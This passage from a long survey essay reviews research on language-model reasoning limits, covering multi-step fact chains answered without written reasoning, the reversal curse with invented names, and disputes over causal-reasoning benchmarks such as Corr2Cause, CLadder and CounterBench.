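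Memorised pairs plausibly explain some of the success on well-known films and landmarks, but they are unlikely to explain success on the chains about atomic numbers and ages at death, because hardly anybody writes about which element's atomic number matches Tesla's age at death. The researcher also chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Memorisation can't explain the success with fictional people either. It probably inflates scores on ordinary trivia, but most of the progress from 9.7% to 60% is likely to be real.

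### Immediate answers from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

Chains of facts are an unusual kind of question, so progress on them may not show whether immediate answers have improved elsewhere. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report a study of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, that had to answer immediately on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

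The study measures each model by its time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For some questions, Ward and colleagues got the human times from existing records or small trials they ran. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

The time horizon for immediate answers doubled about every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days) and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 4 and the second by about 16. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

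That is plausible, but the two doubling times are not strong evidence for it. The 182 days lies inside the interval for immediate answers, so the true rates could be the same. The tasks also differ: one study used long software jobs and the other mostly short questions. Some questions in the benchmarks for immediate answers test only recall, so a model can improve on them by knowing more. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are better evidence of what writing adds, because the questions were the same with and without it.

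### Longer chains with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI, 3 September 2026) far exceeded this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon for immediate answers between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The earlier trend had implied about 7 minutes by 2028. The range is wide because few test questions were hard enough to show where Astra starts to fail. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

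Rohan Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test questions. To check, he wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of facts, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The service reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

Four of the questions end the same way. The model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces the starting point with a description of it. Two others ask for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the name of a grain.

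| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sake (physicist) | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| The Japanese flag (physicist) | 4 | 100% | 5% |
| Belgrade (element) | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube (element) | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm (element) | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace (element) | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Sol's failure on the two-step question may have more to do with spelling than with combining facts, since the question depends on the letters inside a word. Astra's 20% on the longest chain is also weak evidence of success, because most surnames have between four and eight letters, and a guess among the matching elements would be right about as often. But guessing can't explain the other scores, and Subramani made up the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

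The reason for the improvement is unknown. The Information, a news site, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, meaning it sends its internal values through the same layers more than once. As Sebastian Raschka explains, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B does this by running its 22 layers twice, so it does as much processing as a 44-layer model while storing the parameters of only 22. A second pass gives the network another chance to look up a fact stored in an early layer. Zhang and colleagues' small network succeeded with the same change.

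Subramani leans towards this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed the design. Its chief scientist said only that the computational depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra is very likely looped, but attributes most of its general performance to better training and data.

### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change |
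|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks fail on new kinds of SCAN command, November 2017 | Written steps | Overcome with help | 54 | Least-to-most prompting and a pretrained model |
| Models miss two-step questions although they know both parts, October 2022 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | About 39 | Written-out reasoning and better models |
| The same claim | Immediate answer | Overcome, provisionally | About 47 | Unknown, possibly a looped design |
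| Models miss most three-step questions, about January 2026 | Immediate answer | Overcome, provisionally | About 8 | Unknown, possibly a looped design |
| Models fail at four or more steps, about January 2026 | Immediate answer | Persisting | About 8 at the latest test | |
| The same claim | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | 0 | Written-out reasoning |
| Models can't combine two newly trained facts, 2024 | Immediate answer | No verdict | | |

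The SCAN verdict doesn't cover learning a new word from a single use, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

The verdicts for written reasoning rest on Claude Opus 4.5, which scored above 95% on chains of two, three and four facts.

The two provisional verdicts depend on one model and a few questions. No other model tested came close to giving reliable immediate answers, and Gemini 3 Pro missed 40% of two-step questions even with the added numbers. Astra was only sometimes perfect on four or more steps, so the failure persists, though it is much smaller than in January 2026.

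GPT-4o was the most capable model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned to test whether models can combine two newly trained facts, and the later experiments used much smaller networks. Repeating Balesni and colleagues' test on a full-size looped model would show whether the design that helped Zhang and colleagues' network also works at that scale.

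## Reversing learned facts: experiments with invented names

A model can fail to recall a single fact if the question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their example, a model that has learned "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may still be unable to say who the first woman in space was.

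### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues invented their facts to be sure a model had seen each one in only one order. They had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and divided them into three sets of 30. The name always came first in the first set, and the description in the second. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short training texts.

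They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three sets, then asked it about the facts in the first two, using new wordings. These are the results for the largest version.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

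A model that scores zero may still have learned something, since it might make the right name more likely without making it the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. None of the twelve runs showed a significant difference, so larger models had learned no more about the reverse direction than smaller ones.

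The smallest GPT-3 still got no reverse questions right when trained on more text, with 100 wordings of each fact and 40,000 documents in all. Llama models failed in the same way, including on a different task, where they learned instructions about how to answer particular questions. They later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instruction had given the question before the answer, but less than 7% when it had given the answer first.

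A few days later, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported the same failure in models they had trained from scratch on invented biographies. The failure was therefore not limited to fine-tuning on a few thousand short texts, which is unlike the first stage of training, when models learn most of their facts.

The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, and failed only when they had to retrieve it from training. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. The three larger models answered every question correctly, and the smallest got 100% in one direction and 97% in the other.

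### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. For instance, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When asked for a child of each parent in these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it should be compared with 100%, not 79%. The marking was also generous. Because a parent may have several children, GPT-4 got ten tries at each question and needed only one right answer.

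Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they didn't know what text GPT-4 had learned from. OpenAI might also have trained it to avoid giving out information about private people. That can't fully explain the result, because Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent. A likelier reason is that many texts about Cruise mention his mother, but few texts mention her first and then him.

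### The missing term in the training loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. To keep the example short, suppose that the name A and the description B are one token each. For the text "A is B", the loss is

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

The last term gets smaller as the model learns to predict the description from the name. A question that gives the description and asks for the name needs a different probability, and the term that would train it is

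−log p(A | B is)

The loss includes a term for predicting A from B only if some training text puts B before A. The first term in the loss for "A is B" is also for predicting the name A, but no text comes before it, so that term only makes A more likely at the start of a text.

The information needed for the reverse is in principle available, because the probability of a sentence can be split up from either end. As Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out, one can predict each word from the words after it just as well as from the words before it. In the simplest case:

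p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

Ordinary training on a sentence of the form "A is B" teaches a model only to predict B from A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update changes what the network stores about A so that it leads to B, but that nothing in training makes it change what it stores about B. A proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues supports this for a simplified one-layer transformer. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the proof shows that the probability of the correct answer approaches one in the trained direction but never rises above a random guess in the reverse.

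Another possible explanation is that models fail to learn that "parent of" and "child of" are inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the two explanations in a controlled experiment and found that word order was responsible. When the training data contained both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions.

### Reversed text and masked text

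The most direct remedy is to add the missing term, which Golovneva and colleagues did by training models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. Reversing the words doesn't work well, because it turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". It worked better to keep names intact, or to cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverse only the order of the chunks. The table gives the results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on invented celebrities and questioned in the reverse direction.

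| Fine-tuning | Naming the person from the description | Describing the person from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 4% |
| Reversed, names intact | 90% | 6% |
| Reversed in random chunks | 99% | 70% |

An experiment with invented biographies shows that what a model can recall in reverse depends closely on what it was trained to predict. Each biography began with the person's name, so reversing the text put the name after all the details. A model trained on text reversed in random chunks gave the full name 99.8% of the time when given all six details, but never when given only the birth date, because it had been trained to predict the name only from all the details together.

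The gains on real celebrities were small. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and the best one named the celebrity 3.6% of the time when given the parent. An ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation did so 0.9% of the time.

Masked models learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. When the hidden word is the name in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, so it is trained in the reverse direction without any reversed text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill in gaps, named about 80% of people from their descriptions, while Llama named none. Fine-tuning Llama with a changed objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

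Diffusion language models apply the same idea to writing whole texts. They start with every position masked and fill in the words over several rounds. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested one of them, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems.

| Model | Giving the next line | Giving the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 48.8% | 42.4% |

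LLaDA's gap is smaller mostly because it was worse than GPT-4o at producing the next line. But it was also better at producing the previous line, even though GPT-4o was trained with much more data and computation.

Diffusion models still show the failure, but less severely. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25% of the time. But it also scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", where the answer is still B, so some of the drop comes from unfamiliar wording, not direction.

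Jeon and colleagues explain why masked training helps with reverse questions. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches the model to predict A when B comes after the gap, but in the reverse question B comes before it. They show that a one-layer masked model stores the link from B to A once, regardless of their order. Position affects only how strongly the model draws on B when filling the gap, so training on one order also helps with the other. Their experiments on LLaDA and another large diffusion model fit this account. As of October 2026, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists reversal failures among the problems that attention in both directions does not eliminate.

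### One fact or two entries

These remedies might lead the model to store one fact that it can use in both directions, or to store a separate fact for the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They showed models most facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations were reversible, then tested whether the models could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. They compared ordinary next-token training with a masked model and with a next-token model that first saw a copy of each sentence with words hidden. Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero.

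| Invented facts | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Same methods, but never hiding the source name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between 1,000 made-up entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The source name is A in "A is B". In the experiment shown in the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues still hid other words but never made the model reconstruct A, and it failed every reverse question. This is strong evidence that success on reverse questions depends on training the model to reconstruct A, and that reading in both directions is not enough.

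They then compared the network's internal values when it answered a forward question and the matching reverse one, and found them far apart. In the next-token model, a simple classifier given the difference between two sets of values could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. The model therefore seems to store the two directions separately, although the test could have missed a more complicated link between them.

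In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Wang and Sun (2025) found that next-token training can produce reversal. They gave each person and relation its own single symbol and trained small transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-way facts, scoring 0.81 to 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. A network can therefore learn a general rule of reversal from other facts, so the simplest version of the missing-term argument is too strong. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token model did not learn such a rule from its 1,000 entities, so Wang and Sun's result may depend on details such as their three million training steps.

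A model's ability to reverse learned facts depends on the names used. When Wang and Sun replaced each person's symbol with a first and a last name, each shared by ten people, accuracy fell to 0.0% in every version they tried. They propose two causes for the drop.

The first is that the network represents a person in one way when it reads the name and in another when it is about to write it. Balesni and colleagues suggested much the same for models that fail to combine two newly trained facts. The second is that similar names interfere with each other. Suppose two names produce activity patterns α and β in one layer, and training pushes the network's representations of the two people in the directions g and h. For a small step size η, the first person's representation then changes by

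η × (α·α) × g + η × (α·β) × h

If the patterns don't overlap, α·β is zero and the second part disappears. Otherwise, learning something about one person also changes what the network stores about the other.

Wang and Sun tested both causes by changing the network's design. When the network predicted its own internal representation of a person instead of the name, it could often reverse facts again, though it did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared a name. Adding a memory layer that gave each name its own entry helped much more. But Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network the representations of people would form, and to assume that every name belongs to one person. The results support their explanation, but the design is not yet practical for building a chatbot.

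Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left the design alone and changed only the training text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (Six copies.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

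The second and third kinds are the "identity bridge", and add no information about who is married to whom. With this added text, the model answered correctly about half the time when asked for the wife of Bob, compared with almost never after ordinary training. No training text gave Alice as the answer to a question that mentioned Bob. But the second kind did have Alice as an answer, which partly fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to practise producing the source name.

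The recipe is fragile. It failed when Ma and colleagues replaced the second kind with the plainer "The name of Alice is? Alice." The model often named Bob as his own wife because it had learned to copy the last name in the question. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for names of two tokens and about 10% for names of three. Multi-token names were also the obstacle in Wang and Sun's experiments.

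### Reverse questions to deployed models

Deployed models are trained on so much text that many facts appear in it in both orders. *RECALL* (2025) adds that repeated passages can let a model recall earlier text from later text. Both effects would hide the failure to reverse facts when the facts are well known, but the failure would remain for rare ones.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig. A reverse question asks for the item that comes first, here the band. To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model could complete the original passage or answer a question placed right after it. If it could, they counted the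 fact as stored.

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer of its stored facts when the question was reversed. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 33% on questions about celebrities' parents to measure progress, because most of those parents are far more obscure than the subjects of Wikipedia articles.

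When the models had four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. That may go too far, because once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check whether Oasis leads to the Boardwalk club, which is the direction it was trained on.

Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2, with gains of 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones. Across the reasoning models, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without it. Since each question concerns a single fact, Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. On reverse questions, a model could plausibly do this by listing candidates, such as bands from Manchester, and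 checking each in the forward direction. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't reliably recall 11–12% of the facts.

The question about Tom Cruise's mother can no longer test whether a model can reverse a learned fact. Berglund and colleagues' paper contains the statement "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", in the order that had been rare before. Golovneva and colleagues printed a sentence about Cruise's birth backwards, which also puts his mother first. A model trained on these papers, or on the many discussions of them, can answer correctly by recalling the text in the order it was written. A good retest needs invented facts, or real ones that the training text gives in only one order. For most deployed models, outsiders can't check whether a real fact meets that condition.

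### Do people show the same asymmetry?

People also have trouble reversing what they have learned, to some extent. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the US anthem. It gave the wrong line, but when asked for the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", it correctly gave the "O say" line. Many people who can sing the anthem would also have to start from the beginning to find the earlier line. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall sequences backwards than forwards. According to one, the two directions rely on different mechanisms. In other research, primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned.

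Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people's accuracy drops to zero when a question is reversed, as GPT-3's did. They take it as obvious that a person who learns the fact about Tereshkova can answer in both directions, but they did not run their experiment on people. A fair test on people would need a delay between reading and answering, because someone who has just read the sentence is like a model with the fact in its prompt. It would also have to ask different people the two questions, since the first gives away the answer to the second.

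Calderon and colleagues see another similarity in the "tip of the tongue" state, when people are sure they know a word but can produce it only after some thought. People also often recognise an answer they couldn't recall. These parallels make the partial failures of GPT-5 look fairly human, but they don't explain why a model can train on 30 wordings of a fact and learn nothing about its reverse.

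### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't reverse a newly trained fact, September 2023 | Ordinary training, immediate answer | Persisting | At least 28 at the latest test | |
| The same claim, for recalling names | Changed training, immediate answer | Overcome with help | 6 | Training on reversed text |
| Models recall well-known facts less well in reverse, September 2023 | Immediate answer | Persisting | About 30 at the latest test | |
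| The same claim | Written reasoning | Overcome with help, provisionally | About 30 | Written-out reasoning |
| Models can't reverse a fact in the prompt | Immediate answer | Overcome | 0 | None needed |

The first verdict rests on recent tests of small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. None of these experiments fine-tuned a leading model of 2026 on invented facts. Size alone probably wouldn't help, since Berglund and colleagues found no improvement as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

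The provisional verdict is based on GPT-5, which recalled about 93% of its stored facts from reverse questions when it could reason. The verdict doesn't cover newly trained facts, because models had to answer immediately in the experiments on those.

The last row is included because people sometimes cite the reversal curse as proof that models can't infer "B is A" from "A is B" at all. Berglund and colleagues never claimed this, and their original paper showed it to be false.

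## Causal reasoning: benchmark results and the dispute over what they measure

The reversal experiments used invented names so that the answers could not already be in any model's training data. This is harder to do with questions about cause and effect, because ordinary text is full of statements about what causes what. A model can correctly state that smoking causes cancer by repeating such text, without any causal reasoning. Since Marcus's prompts of 2020, the dispute has therefore shifted from how often models answer correctly toward how they produce their answers.

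### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. The first, seeing, is about what one observation tells us about another, such as how often people who take a drug recover. The second, doing, is about what would happen if somebody intervened, such as by giving the drug to everyone. The third, imagining otherwise, is about counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug.

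Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often overall, but doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill. Severity is a common cause, since it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. If it is the only one, the effect of giving the drug is

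P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where x is the treatment, y is recovery and z is severity. The formula weights each group by its share of all patients, which is one half here, and not by its share of those who took the drug:

- With the drug: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%
- Without it: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

So in this case the drug helps. But suppose patients took it before anyone measured severity, and the drug itself made many of them severely ill. The table could look the same, yet the right comparison would be 58% with 72%, and the drug would do harm. We can't tell from the numbers alone which of these happened.

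Counterfactuals need even more information. Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and did not recover. Recovery rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it are not enough to determine whether this patient would have recovered without it. The drug might save 10 in every 100 severely ill patients and harm none, in which case this patient would not have recovered without it either. Or it might save 50 and prevent 40 others from recovering, in which case this patient would have had an 80% chance of recovering without it.

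### The causal parrots argument

The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. Without causal assumptions, observations of a system are not enough to determine what would happen if someone intervened in it, or what would have happened if something had been different. This seems to mean that no amount of training data could teach a model about causes.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, point out that training text contains the conclusions of people who have already done experiments, so a model can learn from Wikipedia that air gets colder with altitude without ever seeing a temperature measurement. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts from its training text. They also make the strong claim that language models "cannot be causal".

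Pearl had expressed a similar view on social media before the paper came out in August 2023: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever." Zečević and colleagues say this remark helped prompt their work.

The theorem supports the strong claim less well than it may seem to. It limits what follows from data without causal assumptions, but a question can supply those assumptions, as the drug example did. Answering it then takes only calculation, which the theorem does not rule out. Zečević and colleagues' title is also stricter than their formal account, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model gives the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. Their "cannot" must therefore refer to something more, such as understanding, and test scores can't settle whether a model has it.

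Their conjecture about recitation is easier to test. It predicts that models will fail when nobody has written down the answer.

### Familiar pairs

In May 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of causal tasks, including deciding which of two variables causes the other. According to the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022, later extended to cover this work), the models beat existing algorithms on such pairs. They also scored 92% on counterfactual questions, 20 percentage points above the previous best, and 86% at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in described cases.

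The older algorithms tried to infer the direction of causation from the data, while the language models used the variables' names and descriptions. If the variables are named "altitude" and "temperature", a model needs only general knowledge to tell which one affects the other. This can be very useful to a scientist, but a causal parrot would do the same, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

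### From correlation to cause

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (June 2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that replaces familiar variable names with letters. It has more than 200,000 questions about systems of two to six variables. Each question lists the correlations in a system with no hidden variables, and the model has to say whether a proposed causal relation must hold.

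The PC algorithm is a standard method for determining whether A directly causes C in a system where A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other.

1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between A and B, because they are independent.
3. Work out the direction of the other links. If C caused both A and B, or if one of them affected the other through C, then A and B would be correlated. They are not, so both arrows must point to C.
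4. Check the proposed relation. Only the graph A → C ← B is left, so A does directly cause C and the answer is "valid".

Rain and a sprinkler that both wet the grass form such a system. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C in only one of them, so the answer is "invalid".

About 85% of the test questions have the answer "invalid", so a model can score 85% accuracy by never saying anything else. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's "valid" answers are right) with recall (how many of the valid relations it finds):

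F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model and method | Year of test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 29 |
| BART MNLI, the best of 17 models without fine-tuning | 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on Corr2Cause | 2023 | 86 |
| The same, with the variables renamed | 2023 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 2025 | 65 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 2025 | 66 |
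| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 2025 | 80 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 2025 | 84 |

The best fine-tuned model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 95 on the original questions, 68 when the variables were renamed and 55 when the hypotheses were reworded. Renaming only changed A, B and C to Z, Y and X, which does not affect the logic. The fine-tuned models had therefore largely learned the wording of the questions, as one would expect from the parrot argument.

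The 2025 results come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), which used no fine-tuning. The single prompt named the PC algorithm and listed its steps. In the four-prompt version, the model did one step at a time, and a short program passed each result to the next prompt but did none of the inference. Both models were nearly perfect at finding the links and the first arrows, and o3-mini made most of its errors in the last step, checking the proposed relation.

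A program generated the systems in these questions, so no text states whether A causes C in them, and reciting causal facts can't explain the scores. In a sense the models do recite the algorithm instead, as a defender of the parrot argument could reply, but so does a student who applies a method from a textbook, and we would normally call that reasoning. The scores don't show whether the models would have chosen the right method without help from the prompts.

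The prompt accounted for only part of the improvement. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had already split the same algorithm into subquestions. Five older models improved, and the gains persisted after renaming and rewording, but most of the F1 scores stayed below 50, according to Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not repeat the renaming test on the reasoning models, an unfortunate omission because that test had revealed the weakness of the fine-tuned models.

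### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and another group published in December 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and calculates the answer. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the model must extract the causal structure from the story and then apply the rules of causal inference to it. CLadder's developers concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

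Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and published their results in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* in October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | |
| GPT-4 | 71% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 94% |

Clarke and colleagues don't believe that these numbers show steady progress from near chance to near mastery. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". The random forest scored 87%. For many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities is enough, so a model rarely has to do the full calculation that the drug example needs.

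Removing the causal graph and the background from CLadder's questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though many of the questions should then be impossible to answer properly. When Clarke and colleagues removed the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. CLadder has been online since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned its patterns in training.

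Their evidence that CLadder is a poor test is convincing, but their explanation of the high scores is weaker, and some of their own results count against it. GPT-5.2's training text was the same whether reasoning was on or off, yet turning reasoning on raised its score by 15 points. A memorised shortcut, such as comparing two numbers, should not need much written reasoning.

The scores on particular kinds of question don't fit well either.

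| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 59% | 95% | 70% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Whether to adjust for a common cause | 62% | 93% | 92% | 92% |

Collider bias is the misleading correlation that appears when one looks only at cases with a shared effect. Among famous people, for example, talent and good looks may seem to exclude each other, because either can make a person famous. In CLadder's collider bias questions, the right answer to "does one affect the other?" is always no. That is about the easiest pattern in the benchmark to memorise, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol often answered wrongly. All three models did well on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest was at chance, so they must have used a different method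 from the random forest, plausibly calculating the answer.

Clarke and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when they deleted the word "hard" from "hard-working". Reasoning was probably off in these runs, since GPT-5.2 gets 99% of such questions right with it on.

Some of the benchmark's questions are also faulty. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked 50 of CLadder's questions by hand and found problems in eight, such as missing information. If that rate is typical, even a model that reasoned perfectly might not score much above 95%. They also found that training one small model on examples adapted from CLadder raised its CLadder score from 71% to 82% but lowered its average over seven causal benchmarks from 58% to 54%. This supports Clarke and colleagues' warning that a model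 can get better at CLadder without getting better at causal reasoning.

### Invented words and contradictory scores

*CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions, replaces the names of events with invented words such as "Ziklo". A question might state that one event causes a second, which causes a third, and so on, then ask whether the last would still happen without the first. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no. Published scores on it differ widely.

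| Test | Model and prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o, guided steps | 76% |
| Dai and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 68% |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Clarke and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning, one-word answer | 50% |

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models scored nearly 90% when they had to check each step and go back if something didn't fit. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used CounterBench only for comparison, and all six models it tested scored between 77% and 86%.

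Clarke and colleagues take the chance-level scores as a sign that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But GPT-5.5 is unlikely to lack an ability that a model with 4 billion parameters partly has. A model can also score 50% by giving the same answer every time, which GPT-4o mini did on four of the five kinds of question in Chen and colleagues' test. The low scores may also be partly due to wording, since Dai and colleagues classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. For example, the phrase "V1 and V2 together cause V3" arguably doesn't specify whether V1 or V2 alone would be enough.

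The view that models learned CLadder's shortcuts has a further problem. The random forest got 79% on CounterBench, and small models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder examples got 59% to 72%. If GPT-5.5 had learned the same patterns from its training text, it should have done at least as well. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to rely on the same features as the random forest.

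### Newer tests

It is difficult to write questions that no model has seen. The benchmark CausalProbe 2024 was an attempt, but *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that models may still have read similar material.

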